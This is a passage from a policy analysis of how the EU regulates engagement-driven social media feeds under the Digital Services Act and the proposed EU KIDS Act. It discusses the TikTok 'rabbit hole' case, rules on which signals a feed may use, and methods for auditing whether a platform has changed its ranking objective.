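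Morgan also doubts that the cases would survive in court. EU law allows penalties only where a rule is clear enough for people to foresee what it requires. The DSA requires companies to reduce risks to well-being, but doesn't mention infinite scroll or define addictive design. The Commission could have explained its expectations in guidelines under Article 35, much as it did for the protection of minors under Article 28, before accusing anyone of a breach. The objection is serious, though Morgan agrees that action against compulsive design is overdue.

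### The decisions so far

The Commission has fined three companies under the DSA, and has settled other matters by accepting commitments.

| Date | Company | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | TikTok | Rewards for using TikTok Lite | Scheme withdrawn from the EU |
| June 2025 | AliExpress | Several concerns, including transparency of adverts and recommendations | Binding commitments |
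| December 2025 | X | Paid blue checkmarks, the advert archive and researchers' access to data | €120 million fine |
| December 2025 | TikTok | Transparency of adverts | Binding commitments |
| May 2026 | Temu | Assessment of risks from illegal products | €200 million fine |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | Assessment and reduction of risks from illegal products | €550 million fine |

The fine on X, the first under the DSA, was for failures of transparency, as Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, although people sometimes cite it as proof that the EU is regulating algorithms. X's blue checkmark misled users about who was behind an account, and the failings in its advert archive and data access made it harder for outsiders to study the platform. X has appealed. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing the archive and data access.

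In January 2026, the Commission extended a separate, unfinished investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

The AliExpress fine does concern recommendations. The Commission found that the company had not properly assessed how its recommender and advertising systems helped to spread illegal products, as Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) reports. This is a useful precedent because it shows that the Commission can fine a company heavily for failing to assess the risks of its recommender system properly. A shop is an easier case than a social feed, though, because the law already defines which products are illegal, while most of the posts that worry critics of social media are lawful.

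### Who decides whether a measure works

Supporters of open-ended duties can point to how quickly the technology changes. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026. ChatGPT didn't exist when the EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, but Articles 34 and 35 can apply to it as written. A law that fixed the weights in a 2022 ranking formula would not cover it. Solarova and colleagues also warn that very detailed standards could become too rigid for platforms that differ widely and keep changing.

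Critics reply that open-ended duties let companies judge their own success. Some of the best evidence comes from internal documents disclosed in American lawsuits. When TikTok developed screen-time tools for minors and heavy users, its leadership said it could accept a 5% drop in the time those users spent on the app. Staff then tracked the tools' effects to make sure the drop stayed within that limit.

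Chapman and Steinberg calculate what this meant for the heaviest users. A tenth of those aged 13 to 17 were spending more than 242 minutes a day on TikTok. For someone at that level, a 5% cut would remove about 12 minutes and leave 3 hours and 50 minutes. TikTok's own tests found that the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. A tool meant to reduce screen time could therefore fail its launch test if it reduced screen time too much. Facebook similarly judged changes to its "meaningful social interactions" metric by their effect on that metric.

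Few minors used such tools anyway, and adoption was often below 2%. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on its optional break reminders. According to one internal TikTok document, minors lack the "executive function" to control their screen time voluntarily, which is a strong argument against relying on voluntary tools. Yet both companies list such tools as safety measures in their DSA reports and omit the adoption figures.

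TikTok also had data on use at night, one of the signs the Commission says it disregarded. An internal study found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m.

Most of these documents come from the people suing the companies, who naturally chose the most damaging ones. Meta says they give a partial picture. Many are undated or several years old, and some cover only American users. Even so, they show that the companies could measure whether their tools worked, so the absence of such figures from the European reports is hard to excuse.

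The Commission can overrule a company's judgement that its measures are good enough. It examined TikTok's internal data as well as its reports, and provisionally rejected the tools that TikTok had presented as safeguards. But this took two years, and TikTok can continue to treat its measures as adequate until there is a final decision.

A regulator could keep the duties open-ended and still be strict about evidence. Chapman wants measurable targets for how many people use safety tools and how those tools affect behaviour, with independent monitoring afterwards. The AliExpress commitments already include a trustee who monitors whether the company keeps them. A target for the time that under-16s spend on an app after midnight, for example, would still make sense if the company replaced its ranking system. But the company might meet it by locking under-16s out at midnight and leaving the feed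 unchanged for the rest of the day.

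## Rules that name the signals a feed may use

A rule that bars a feed from learning from viewing time would require the company to change the feed itself, so a midnight lockout wouldn't satisfy it. Since July 2025, the European Commission has tried this approach in guidelines on minors, a case against TikTok and a bill called the EU KIDS Act. The guidelines aren't binding, the case has only reached a provisional charge, and the bill is still a proposal. No company in the EU yet has a settled legal duty to stop ranking by watch time.

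Such a rule could probably interrupt the loop in which a feed shows people more and more of whatever they linger on. It would do less to change the objective, because a company could still use the permitted data to rank for engagement.

### The guidelines on minors

Article 28 of the DSA requires all but small platforms to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security if minors can use the service. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) apply this requirement to recommender systems. Platforms should give priority to explicit signals and rely on implicit ones only after assessing that this serves the minor's best interests.

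The guidelines define implicit signals as data a system uses to infer preferences, such as viewing time and click rates. Explicit signals include chosen topics, survey answers, reports and buttons such as "show me less", along with "other quality-based signals", a phrase that could cover almost any signal.

Neither definition mentions likes. A company could argue that a like is an interaction showing an explicit preference. If that argument succeeded, the company could keep much of its present formula. The Commission seems to disagree, since its case against TikTok counted both likes and viewing as engagement.

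The guidelines also bar platforms from using data on what a minor does on other sites, or data that covers most of what the minor does on the platform. Platforms should ask minors about their interests at sign-up and regularly afterwards. Negative feedback should have a "swift, direct and lasting impact" on recommendations, and minors should be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently.

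One sentence comes close to setting an objective. It is a request that platforms prioritise measures of accuracy, diversity, inclusivity and fairness, with no definition of accuracy. Engineers who build recommender systems often use "accuracy" to mean how well a system predicts what users will do. By that definition, a feed that predicted clicks very well would score highly.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the Commission's guidelines the first regulatory framework to separate implicit signals from explicit ones. But the institute also wanted the Commission to require platforms to optimise for long-term user value, and to advise them on using predictions based on stated preferences. The guidelines' chapter on recommender systems does neither, so it is unclear whether a prediction of what a child would say, based on what the child watched, counts as an explicit signal.

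The Commission has committed to using the guidelines as its benchmark when it applies Article 28, so a company that ignores them takes a risk. Following them doesn't guarantee compliance, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article with final authority. The company also carries out the best-interests assessment itself. It could conclude, perhaps correctly, that using watch time helps a 14-year-old find good chemistry videos.

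### How a feed narrows

The TikTok case, announced on 6 November 2026, concerns what the European Commission calls the "rabbit hole effect". In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission alleges that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, and that this can do harm when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission named anxiety, low self-esteem and the worsening of existing eating disorders among the possible effects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026).

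A small model, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose 5% of the videos in a teenager's feed are about dieting, and the teenager watches each of them twice as long as other videos. After every session, the system gives each subject a share of the next feed equal to its share of viewing time. If dieting has a share s in one session, its share in the next is:

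next share = 2s / (1 + s)

The share grows from 5% to about 10% after one session, 30% after three and 63% after five. The teenager never searched for dieting, followed anyone or pressed a button. They may have kept watching because the videos upset them, but the system counts that as interest.

The investigators deliberately looked at videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called these the "least harmful" category and gave "what I eat in a day" videos and the "SkinnyTok" trend as examples. The officials said such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition. The choice also makes the case simpler, because TikTok could have responded to rule-breaking videos by deleting them, and the argument would then have been about moderation.

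### Why TikTok's safeguards failed, in the Commission's view

TikTok has three main tools against repetition. It spreads similar videos out ("dispersion"), and it lets users refresh their feed or mark a video as "not interested". The Commission provisionally found all three ineffective. It said dispersion didn't reduce similar recommendations enough. Officials told Martin that refreshing helps only briefly, and that "not interested" stops working after a while.

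The model suggests why.

| Safeguard, used after five sessions | Share of dieting videos straight afterwards | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 77% one session later |
| Refresh that returns the feed to its starting mix | 5% | 63% again after five more sessions |
| "Not interested", if one press undoes one session's growth | 46% | 63% again after one more session |
| Dispersion that forbids two dieting videos in a row | At most 50% | Stays at or below 50% |

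In each case the system keeps learning from viewing time, so it either rebuilds the old feed or pushes against the limit. The Commission made a similar criticism in a press release, saying that TikTok's algorithm puts viewing time above people's "choice to see less of certain content" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026).

The Commission therefore said that TikTok needs to change the design of its feed, for example by relying more on users' explicit preferences, no longer using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, making the controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly. The case rests on the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35, which protect adults as well as children. The published demands aren't limited to minors' accounts.

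Commission officials told journalists that the case was "addressing a business model", and that EU regulators had never before directly challenged the engagement-based recommendations of a major social media platform. This slightly overstates how new the case is, since the Commission had already told Meta in July to make its systems less engagement-oriented. But the demand to Meta did not specify a signal. An order to stop using viewing time is specific enough for an engineer to act on, at least once someone has decided which parts of the system it covers.

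The remedy applies regardless of what a video is about, so someone who likes chess and never presses anything would also get a worse feed. Ignoring the subject makes the remedy easier to defend against critics of state control, since officials wouldn't have to decide which lawful videos deserve less attention. Bringing the case did, however, require them to decide that repeated videos about dieting and sadness are harmful.

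### TikTok's own assessment

TikTok had itself described the problem in its 2025 risk report, calling it "Concentrated Content". The company accepted that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can affect well-being even when every video follows the rules, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

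The report gives a single set of ratings to "Online Engagement Risks", a category that covers repeated exposure, extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok rates the severity as medium-high and the probability as likely. It rates the overall risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. A reader can't tell how risky TikTok considers rabbit holes in particular, or whether it thinks they are worse for a 13-year-old than for an adult.

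TikTok supports the lower rating by citing its removal of videos that broke its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that this evidence doesn't fit the safeguard. Dispersion works on videos that TikTok allows, so the number of banned videos removed can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video in a row on the same theme. The report doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

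TikTok measures its user controls by how many people use them. For example, 2.6 million Europeans had used its filters by March 2025. A better measure would be how much less often TikTok recommends similar content after someone sets a filter or presses "not interested". TikTok could calculate this from its own logs, and it would be useful even if few people used the tools.

TikTok probably had the means to measure dispersion too. Martin cites an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A single case can't show whether the changes would have made a difference, but comparing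 the control group with other users should show how much the changes reduced repetition. Isola found little information in the risk report on how often TikTok serves similar videos.

The episode also complicates the case for long holdout groups. *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms withhold changes from some users for at least a year. That seems reasonable for a new way of ranking recipes but much harder to justify for a safety feature. A law that required such groups would need an exception for safety features, or a way to end the holdout early once the benefit was clear.

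TikTok rejected the Commission's findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). In a fuller statement quoted by Bot Mutiny, the company said the Commission had distorted the platform's architecture and that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok didn't specify in its public statement which claims about the architecture were wrong, but it may do so in its written reply after examining the Commission's file.

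The Commission will also consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The Commission could then issue a decision and a fine, or drop the charge. If it took as long as it did with X, the decision would come in about April 2028.

### The EU KIDS Act

A bill proposed by the European Commission could produce a similar rule in a different way, though only for minors. The Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, short for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy", on 17 September 2026. News reports say the Commission "adopted" it, which means only that the Commission agreed on its own draft. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve a text before it becomes law, and either may rewrite it.

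The draft EU KIDS Act would require children to be 15 to open their own account on most social media. Those aged 13 and 14 could use a limited account set up by a parent, for up to an hour a day. According to *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026), a profiling-based recommender system is one of five features that would each bring a service under the age limit. The others include livestreaming to the public and features that encourage uninterrupted viewing, so giving up personalised ranking would not by itself exempt a platform.

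Article 10 deals with ranking for everyone under 18. As Rijo describes it, platforms would have to:

- give priority and primary weight to preferences that users state;
- switch off, by default, recommendations driven by implicit signals from a minor's behaviour;
- stop using personal data collected outside the service;
- keep minors from suggested content that puts them at risk, including through repetition;
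- evaluate their systems with measures of quality, safety and mental health.

Commission officials described a weaker rule to journalists. They said the bill would stop platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals for children, and that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. X could argue that it already doesn't rely solely on engagement, because its formula subtracts points for a predicted "not interested". Rijo's account is probably more reliable because it follows the articles of the draft, but negotiators could turn the stronger version into the weaker one by changing one or two words.

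"Primary weight" has the same problem as the 30% rule discussed earlier, because a platform can get around it by adjusting the scale of its signals. The switch-off is harder to get around, because the platform can't rescale a signal that its system doesn't receive.

Other parts of the design respond to complaints about the DSA. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said it would be "for platforms to show they are safe by design", which is close to the reversed burden of proof that Amnesty's Dittmer asked for. In September, a senior official suggested that a list of permitted and forbidden features could also speed up enforcement (Brandstätter, 2026, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*). A regulator would need to prove that a feed used watch time without the required choice, but would not have to prove that the feed made people ill,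 which is harder.

The EU may have a constitutional reason for writing rules about signals and design. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* ("The planned EU KIDS Act"), explains that protecting young people from harmful media traditionally meant judging individual works, which was a cultural matter and so belonged to the member states. The draft deals almost entirely with how services are built. It would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and Dreyer contrasts this with the non-binding guidelines. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, similarly sees the draft as making some of the guidelines' measures binding and more detailed, mostly enforced by the authorities that already apply the DSA.

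| | Legal status | Whose feeds | Implicit signals | Stated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 28 guidelines | In use, not binding | Minors' | Only after a best-interests assessment | Priority |
| TikTok finding | Provisional charge | Adults' and minors' | No viewing time | More reliance on them |
| KIDS Act, Article 10 | Proposal | Those of anyone not shown to be over 18 | Off by default | Priority and primary weight |

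Some members of the European Parliament wanted to go further. Before the bill came out, a parliamentary committee called for bans on engagement-based recommender systems for minors and on showing them content based on profiling, according to SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures*. Depending on how the law defined profiling, a strict ban on it might rule out a feed built from topics a child had chosen.

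### Adults' feeds

The bill would also affect some adults. Galissaire explains that its design rules apply unless the platform has established that a user is over 18, so an adult whose age the platform couldn't confirm would get a teenager's feed. An adult who wanted a feed that doesn't use watch time might get one by refusing to prove their age. In *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Schmon (2026) objects that the law would put online services behind age gates, spread intrusive age checks and weaken everyone's privacy.

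The Commission scheduled another proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, for 11 November 2026. As a consumer-protection law, it would cover adults. Two days earlier, Isola expected it to make companies offer effective controls for turning off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. These controls would help only people who used them. They would change how videos arrive, but the same ranking system would still choose the videos.

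TikTok recently settled a case in Alabama. Martin reports that Commission officials said the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case, though they had a reason to stress the difference. But the Alabama settlement is final, while TikTok can still contest everything the Commission has asked for.

### Inferring an interest from permitted data

There seems to be no public experiment in which a large platform removed watch time from its ranking and kept everything else the same. TikTok could run one in a few weeks. For now, researchers have to infer the likely effects from how ranking systems work.

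If a rule forbids a feed to use watch time, a model can often infer the same interest from things users do openly, such as choosing topics and following accounts. Suppose 10% of teenagers on an app would linger on dieting videos. At sign-up, 60% of this group choose "fitness" as a topic, compared with 20% of everyone else. In the same group, 30% follow a certain fitness creator, compared with 3% of everyone else. If the two signals are unrelated within each group, a teenager who chose the topic has a 25% chance of belonging to the group that would linger. One who also follows the creator has a 77% chance, so the two signals together give the system most of the information it would have got from watch time.

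It has no information about a teenager who did neither. A ban on using watch time therefore matters most for people who watch without acting, who are also the people most easily caught in the loop described above.

The more serious gap is that a rule on what a system learns from may not restrict what it optimises for. X's score uses viewing time in both ways. The model takes the user's history as input, and the formula adds points for each second the user is predicted to spend on a post. A ban on the first use would still allow the second. A company could train a model on adults to predict how long people watch each video, given their chosen topics and the accounts they follow. It could then use the model to show teenagers the videos with the longest predicted viewing time, without ever recording how long any teenager watched anything. Article 10, as Rijo describes it, switches off signals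 from a minor's own behaviour, and it isn't clear that this would prevent such a system.

A rule on inputs can still change how the feed behaves without changing its objective. In the dieting example, the share of dieting content grew because each session affected what the feed showed in the next. A system that used only the topics the teenager chose would make the same predictions after five sessions as after one, so the share would stay roughly where it began.

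To change the objective, a law would have to cover the predicted actions in the score and the tests that decide which changes launch. The evaluation measures in Article 10 are a start, because they would give the people who approve changes figures on safety and mental health. But a company could collect those figures and still launch whatever raised time spent, unless the law required it to act on them. The effects of a change may also be small. A test needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being. TikTok could easily survey that many, but a service with 20,000 young users would struggle, and a finding of "no measurable harm" from a small test would be very weak evidence of safety.

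### Repetition that users ask for

Stated preferences can produce harmful repetition too. A teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely choose weight loss as a topic. If the app asks for five topics and gives each an equal share of the feed, a fifth of the videos will be about weight loss from the first day. Someone who watches 300 short videos a day would see 60 about weight loss. That share doesn't grow by itself, but 60 a day is already a lot, and the company can say that the user explicitly asked for them.

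Buttons can also restart the loop, because people can press "more like this" as impulsively as they click. The guidelines would still count the press as an explicit signal. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self could press the button too. A company that lost watch time as a signal would have good reason to make the button larger and prompt people to press it more often. The guidelines mention the "deliberative selection" of topics as one kind of explicit signal. A stricter rule might count only choices that people make outside the feed, on a settings page or in a survey.

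Besides their rules on signals, both the guidelines and the bill contain a separate duty to protect minors from content that becomes risky when they see it repeatedly. The guidelines list examples, including unrealistic beauty standards, dieting, and posts that glorify or trivialise anxiety and depression. This duty limits what the feed shows, and would apply even to a topic the child had chosen. It also requires someone to decide which videos belong on the list. The rule on signals avoids such judgments about content only because this duty covers some of them. A classifier could get them wrong, for example by labelling a former patient's recovery diary as a video that glorifies the illness.

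A numerical cap would be easier to check than a general duty. For example, a regulator could allow no more than one video in twenty on any listed subject, whatever signals the system used. TikTok's dispersion already works somewhat like this, but TikTok sets the limit and doesn't publish it. Even with a public cap, a stream of dieting videos might continue under related labels such as "what I eat in a day", gym routines or clothes hauls. A cap also wouldn't cover subjects that nobody had thought to list.

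Ranking political posts by stated preferences may have a different drawback. The audit by Milli and colleagues suggested that it could show people more posts from their own side. The KIDS Act would extend this kind of ranking to 17-year-olds, many of whom will soon vote.

### Users who state nothing

Most people rarely use ranking controls, so a system based on stated preferences will have little information about many of its users. The obvious fallback is to show them whatever is popular locally, as TikTok's non-profiled feed does. A teenager who stated no preferences would then get a feed shaped by everyone else's implicit signals. Such a feed can't target one person's vulnerabilities, which is a real gain, but if an extreme dieting trend became popular, it would reach teenagers who had never shown any interest in it.

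The guidelines partly address the problem of users who have stated no preferences by having platforms ask for them at sign-up. If every teenager had to choose three topics from a list of twenty, all of them would have stated a preference, but the answers would be crude. There are 1,140 ways to choose three topics from twenty, so with 10 million teenagers, an average of nearly 8,800 would share each combination. Some would tap the first three topics to get past the screen. The company would also write the list, and "beauty" or "fitness" could cover both harmless videos and the ones that worry the Commission.

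Companies could respond by asking users better questions, which would be a good result. A short weekly survey about which videos had been worth watching would give the system far more information than a list of topics. Platforms that already run such surveys would have an advantage.

Platforms could also try to regain watch time as a signal. A default can usually be changed, and Rijo's account doesn't cover who could switch implicit signals back on or how often a platform could ask. When Meta hid like counts by default, most users didn't keep them hidden. A teenager with a dull feed might readily accept an offer to "improve your recommendations", especially if it appeared every time the app opened. The final text of the KIDS Act could treat such repeated offers as an infringement of users' autonomy, as the Dutch court treated Meta's resets of the feed.

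## Whether an outsider can tell that the objective has changed

If TikTok announced that it had stopped using viewing time, nobody could confirm this by scrolling through the app. A drop in dieting videos might come from a new objective, a filter added to the old objective, or the end of a trend. Outsiders have six main ways to find out more. Most can show that a feed has changed, but only the company's internal records come close to showing what the feed is now built to maximise.

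| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Which signals and weights the system contains | Which settings are live, and what a trained model has learned |
| Test accounts | How the feed reacts to behaviour that researchers control | How real people react to the feed |
| Data from users | What real people saw | What they would have seen under another ranking |
| Yearly audits (DSA Article 37) | Whether the required controls and procedures exist | Usually, how the feed behaves over time |
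| Researcher access (DSA Article 40) | Patterns across many users | Anything the company doesn't record or hand over |
| The company's own experiments | What a change does to feeds and to people | Changes the company never tests |

Reading the code is the most direct way to see a recommender's formula. Code from Twitter (now X) showed that the formula boosted paying subscribers, which would have been hard to work out from the feed. But few companies publish their code, and even people who read X's code sometimes have to guess which rules are switched on.

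### A test of a legal duty

Researchers can also create accounts, have software use them in a fixed way and record what the platform recommends. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The DSA's Blind Spot* to check compliance with Article 28(2) of the DSA, which forbids platforms to show minors adverts based on profiling. They set up pairs of TikTok accounts in Germany, with one account in each pair registered as 16 or 17 years old and the other as 20 or 21. Both accounts had the same gender and interest, which was beauty, fitness or gaming. For an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, the software watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched the interest and skipped the rest.

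The six accounts received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained some form of advertising. To measure profiling, the team took the share of an account's adverts that matched its interest, then subtracted the share of adverts on that topic among accounts of the same age with other interests.

Formal adverts, which companies pay TikTok to show, were rarer in the minors' feeds than in the adults', and those in the minors' feeds showed no sign of profiling. But the DSA counts a video as an advert only if somebody pays the platform to promote it, so the ban doesn't cover influencers' paid partnerships or brands' own videos. In the minors' feeds, these videos strongly matched the account's interest, and the profiling effect was five to eight times as large as for formal adverts in the adults' feeds.

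TikTok seems to have obeyed the rule as written without changing how its recommender system works. A teenager who likes beauty videos is shown more of them, and many of those videos promote products. The team has no measurements from before the rule applied, though, so it can't prove that the rule caused the difference in formal adverts.

### How many accounts a test needs

Six accounts is also a small sample. Suppose a regulator wants to detect a fall in a theme's share of teenagers' feeds from 20% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the regulator needs about 900 videos from before the change and 900 from after it, if the videos are independent of one another.

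Videos in the same feed aren't independent, because an account that gets one dieting video will probably get more. To allow for this, the regulator has to multiply the number of videos by:

1 + (videos per account − 1) × correlation within an account

With 100 videos per account and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 10.9, so the regulator needs about 9,800 videos, or 99 accounts, in each group. Watching 1,000 videos per account would only reduce this to 91 accounts.

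If the same correlation applied to the study of TikTok's adverts, its 7,095 videos would carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. The study's significance test treats each advert as independent, so the results are probably less certain than they look. But the differences were large, so the main conclusion may well hold.

In a before-and-after comparison, the regulator can also mistake a passing trend for the effect of a law. It could guard against this by running accounts outside the EU as well, but it would then need four groups of a little over 200 accounts each. Platforms try to detect and remove automated accounts, so keeping more than 800 of them running would take a lot of work.

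### The counterfactual test

Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed a test for any rule that says a feed should be similar for two users who differ only in a specified way. For example, a rule might say that articles giving medical advice on Covid-19 shouldn't depend on whether the reader leans left or right. The auditor doesn't need to see the code, only to run the system on chosen inputs:

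1. Choose two inputs that differ only in the respect that shouldn't matter. They can describe invented users.
2. Have the system produce a feed for each.
3. Estimate from each feed the process that generated it, such as the average political lean of its posts.
4. Fail the system if the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

In the simplest case, one number describes each post and the auditor knows how much that number varies. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the system fails if:

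(difference between the two averages)² ÷ variance ≥ (2 ÷ posts per feed) × 3.84

Suppose a theme makes up 20% of one feed and 15% of the other. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the left side is 0.0156. With 100 videos per feed, the threshold is 0.077 and the system passes. With 1,000 videos, the threshold drops to 0.008 and the system fails, so a pass on a short feed is only weak evidence that the two feeds are similar.

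Cen and Shah mainly prove a limit on false accusations. If the system treats the two users alike, the chance that it fails the test is at most 5% as the feeds become very long. Where a single number captures the difference, the test also misses no more violations than the best unbiased test would. They also argue that a pass is evidence about users' decisions, because the test in effect checks whether the two feeds would leave the "most gullible user", who is swayed by everything in the feed, with noticeably different beliefs. If they wouldn't, other users should be safe too.

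The proof assumes that the system draws each post independently, which real feeds don't do. TikTok, for example, spaces out similar videos. The auditor also needs to run the real system on any input, and test accounts are only a rough substitute.

A company can also pass by making its feeds more varied. Suppose the average political lean is −0.1 in one user's feed and +0.1 in the other's, with 100 posts in each. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the left side of the formula is 1 and the system fails by a wide margin. If the company mixes in more extreme posts from both sides until the standard deviation is 0.8, the left side falls to 0.0625 and the system passes, although the averages are just as far apart. Cen and Shah welcome this, because users would see more variety and the company might lose little engagement. A regulator who cared about the averages would have less reason to welcome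 it.

The test suits a ban on viewing time quite well. Two accounts could choose the same topics and follow the same creators, while only one lingers on dieting videos. If their feeds diverge, the system is still learning from viewing time. But if the company used a model trained on adults to predict viewing time from chosen topics, both accounts would get the same feed and the system would pass.

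Comparing two users' feeds also cannot show whether a platform rewards something like accuracy or bridging, since both feeds could be equally bad. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) includes a version of the audit that compares the platform's feed with a reference feed. That might work for a rule with a clear benchmark, such as a chronological feed, but somebody would first have to build a reference feed for bridging.

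### Data from real users

Automated test accounts don't get bored or upset, so they can't show what a feed does to people. Volunteers can fill some of this gap by sharing what they see, through a browser extension or a copy of their data that they request from the company.

The extension that tested five new rankings missed whatever people saw on their phones. People who agree to share their data may also differ from those who refuse. Without an experiment, donated data can show that one person's feed is angrier than another's, but rarely why. Li and colleagues add that extensions are expensive to build and run, and that platforms increasingly restrict collaboration with researchers and automated access to data.

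### Auditors and vetted researchers

Auditors can go inside the company. Article 37 makes each very large platform pay for an independent audit every year. Solarova and colleagues compared four reports from the first round, which covered YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from August 2023 to June 2024. The auditors followed a standard derived from financial auditing. That standard is well suited to confirming that a control exists and works on the day it is checked, but a ranking system can change the next day.

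The reports took very different approaches to the duty to let users choose how posts are ordered. On YouTube, the accounting firm EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options affected them, but did not measure how much. On Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the options existed and were "directly and easily accessible". The Dutch court later found some of these options too hard to reach, though the design could have changed by then.

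KPMG, which audited TikTok, couldn't determine whether choosing an option had properly altered the recommendations throughout the period, because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to the system.

Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok got a negative conclusion where its auditor admitted the limits of the evidence, while other platforms passed on claims with little published support. Because companies hire their own auditors, this gives them a reason to choose less careful ones. The public reports leave out confidential annexes, and later rounds may be more thorough. Still, even an excellent auditor couldn't check feeds against a required objective, because the DSA doesn't set one.

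Article 40 gives outside researchers access to some of the data. They can already ask for public data, such as the number of likes and comments on a post. The Commission has provisionally found that Meta and TikTok made this so difficult that researchers ended up with partial or unreliable data, as Slaughter and May explain. Meta denies any breach. TikTok says loosening its safeguards could conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and wants regulators to clarify which duty comes first.

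Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to request non-public data under a delegated act (detailed rules that supplement the DSA). This data could be far more useful, because public like counts don't show who saw a post or why. Researchers don't seem to have published any studies based on the new access yet.

### How the Commission tested TikTok

The Commission has stronger powers than researchers, and it used them in its case against TikTok's "rabbit holes". Martin reports that officials obtained internal documents and data. They also examined roughly 20,000 videos, and brought in specialists in mental health and in how such systems are designed. The officials had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

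The Commission could plausibly prove its case without examining TikTok's algorithm, because repetition is visible in the feed and TikTok's documents could show what the company knew about it. The Commission would have more need to examine the algorithm if it later had to check that TikTok had stopped using viewing time, since other signals can produce a similar feed.

It is hard to judge whether 20,000 videos are enough without knowing how many accounts they came from. On the assumptions above, 20,000 videos from 200 accounts would provide as much information as about 1,800 independent videos, but 20,000 from ten accounts would provide only as much as about 100. The internal data may have made up for a small sample.

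Officials said they had to keep their specific testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. Volkswagen gamed emissions tests by programming diesel cars to recognise a test and run more cleanly until it ended. A platform that could recognise the Commission's accounts could likewise show them a more varied feed than it shows teenagers.

But TikTok has a right to check and challenge the evidence, and it could face a very large fine. It needs to know how officials labelled the videos and ran their test accounts before it can argue that they mislabelled a recovery diary as harmful, or that the accounts behaved unlike any real teenager. Other scientists would need the same details to judge whether the findings are sound.

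Most of this conflict ends once the tests are over. The Commission could give TikTok the labels, viewing records and calculations in confidence, and never use those accounts again. It would only have to keep secret how it will set up the next accounts. It could also publish the number of accounts and the error rate of its labels, neither of which would help a platform spot a test. It isn't public how much of this TikTok will find in the Commission's file.

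### TikTok's holdout group

A company's own experiments avoid most of these problems because it can assign millions of real users at random and measure both their feeds and their behaviour. TikTok tested a tool that by default prompted users after 60 minutes a day. Average daily use fell only from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024). Test accounts could not have measured this change, and the public learned of it only through a lawsuit.

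When TikTok introduced its safeguard against repetition in 2021, it kept about 10% of American users, or 15 million people, on the old algorithm for up to a year. It wanted to know whether the safer feed would make the app less "sticky", meaning that people would come back less often. The experiment caused an uproar in August 2026. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report on a confidential TikTok review of the case.

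The March 2023 review examined the account of Chase Nasca, the teenager in the control group who later died by suicide. Of the 7,563 videos he saw in his final two weeks, 73% had themes that TikTok's rules allowed, such as sadness or mental-health struggles, and almost 10% broke the rules. The review states that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design".

TikTok has confirmed in court that it runs tests in which some users keep "the original experience", but it denies that this makes the app less safe for them, as Carville and Mekelburg (2026) report in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*. A company often can't know whether a safeguard works until it has compared people with and without it, so some test was reasonable. It is much harder to defend leaving millions of people, including minors, without the safeguard for up to a year to see how much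 it reduced engagement.

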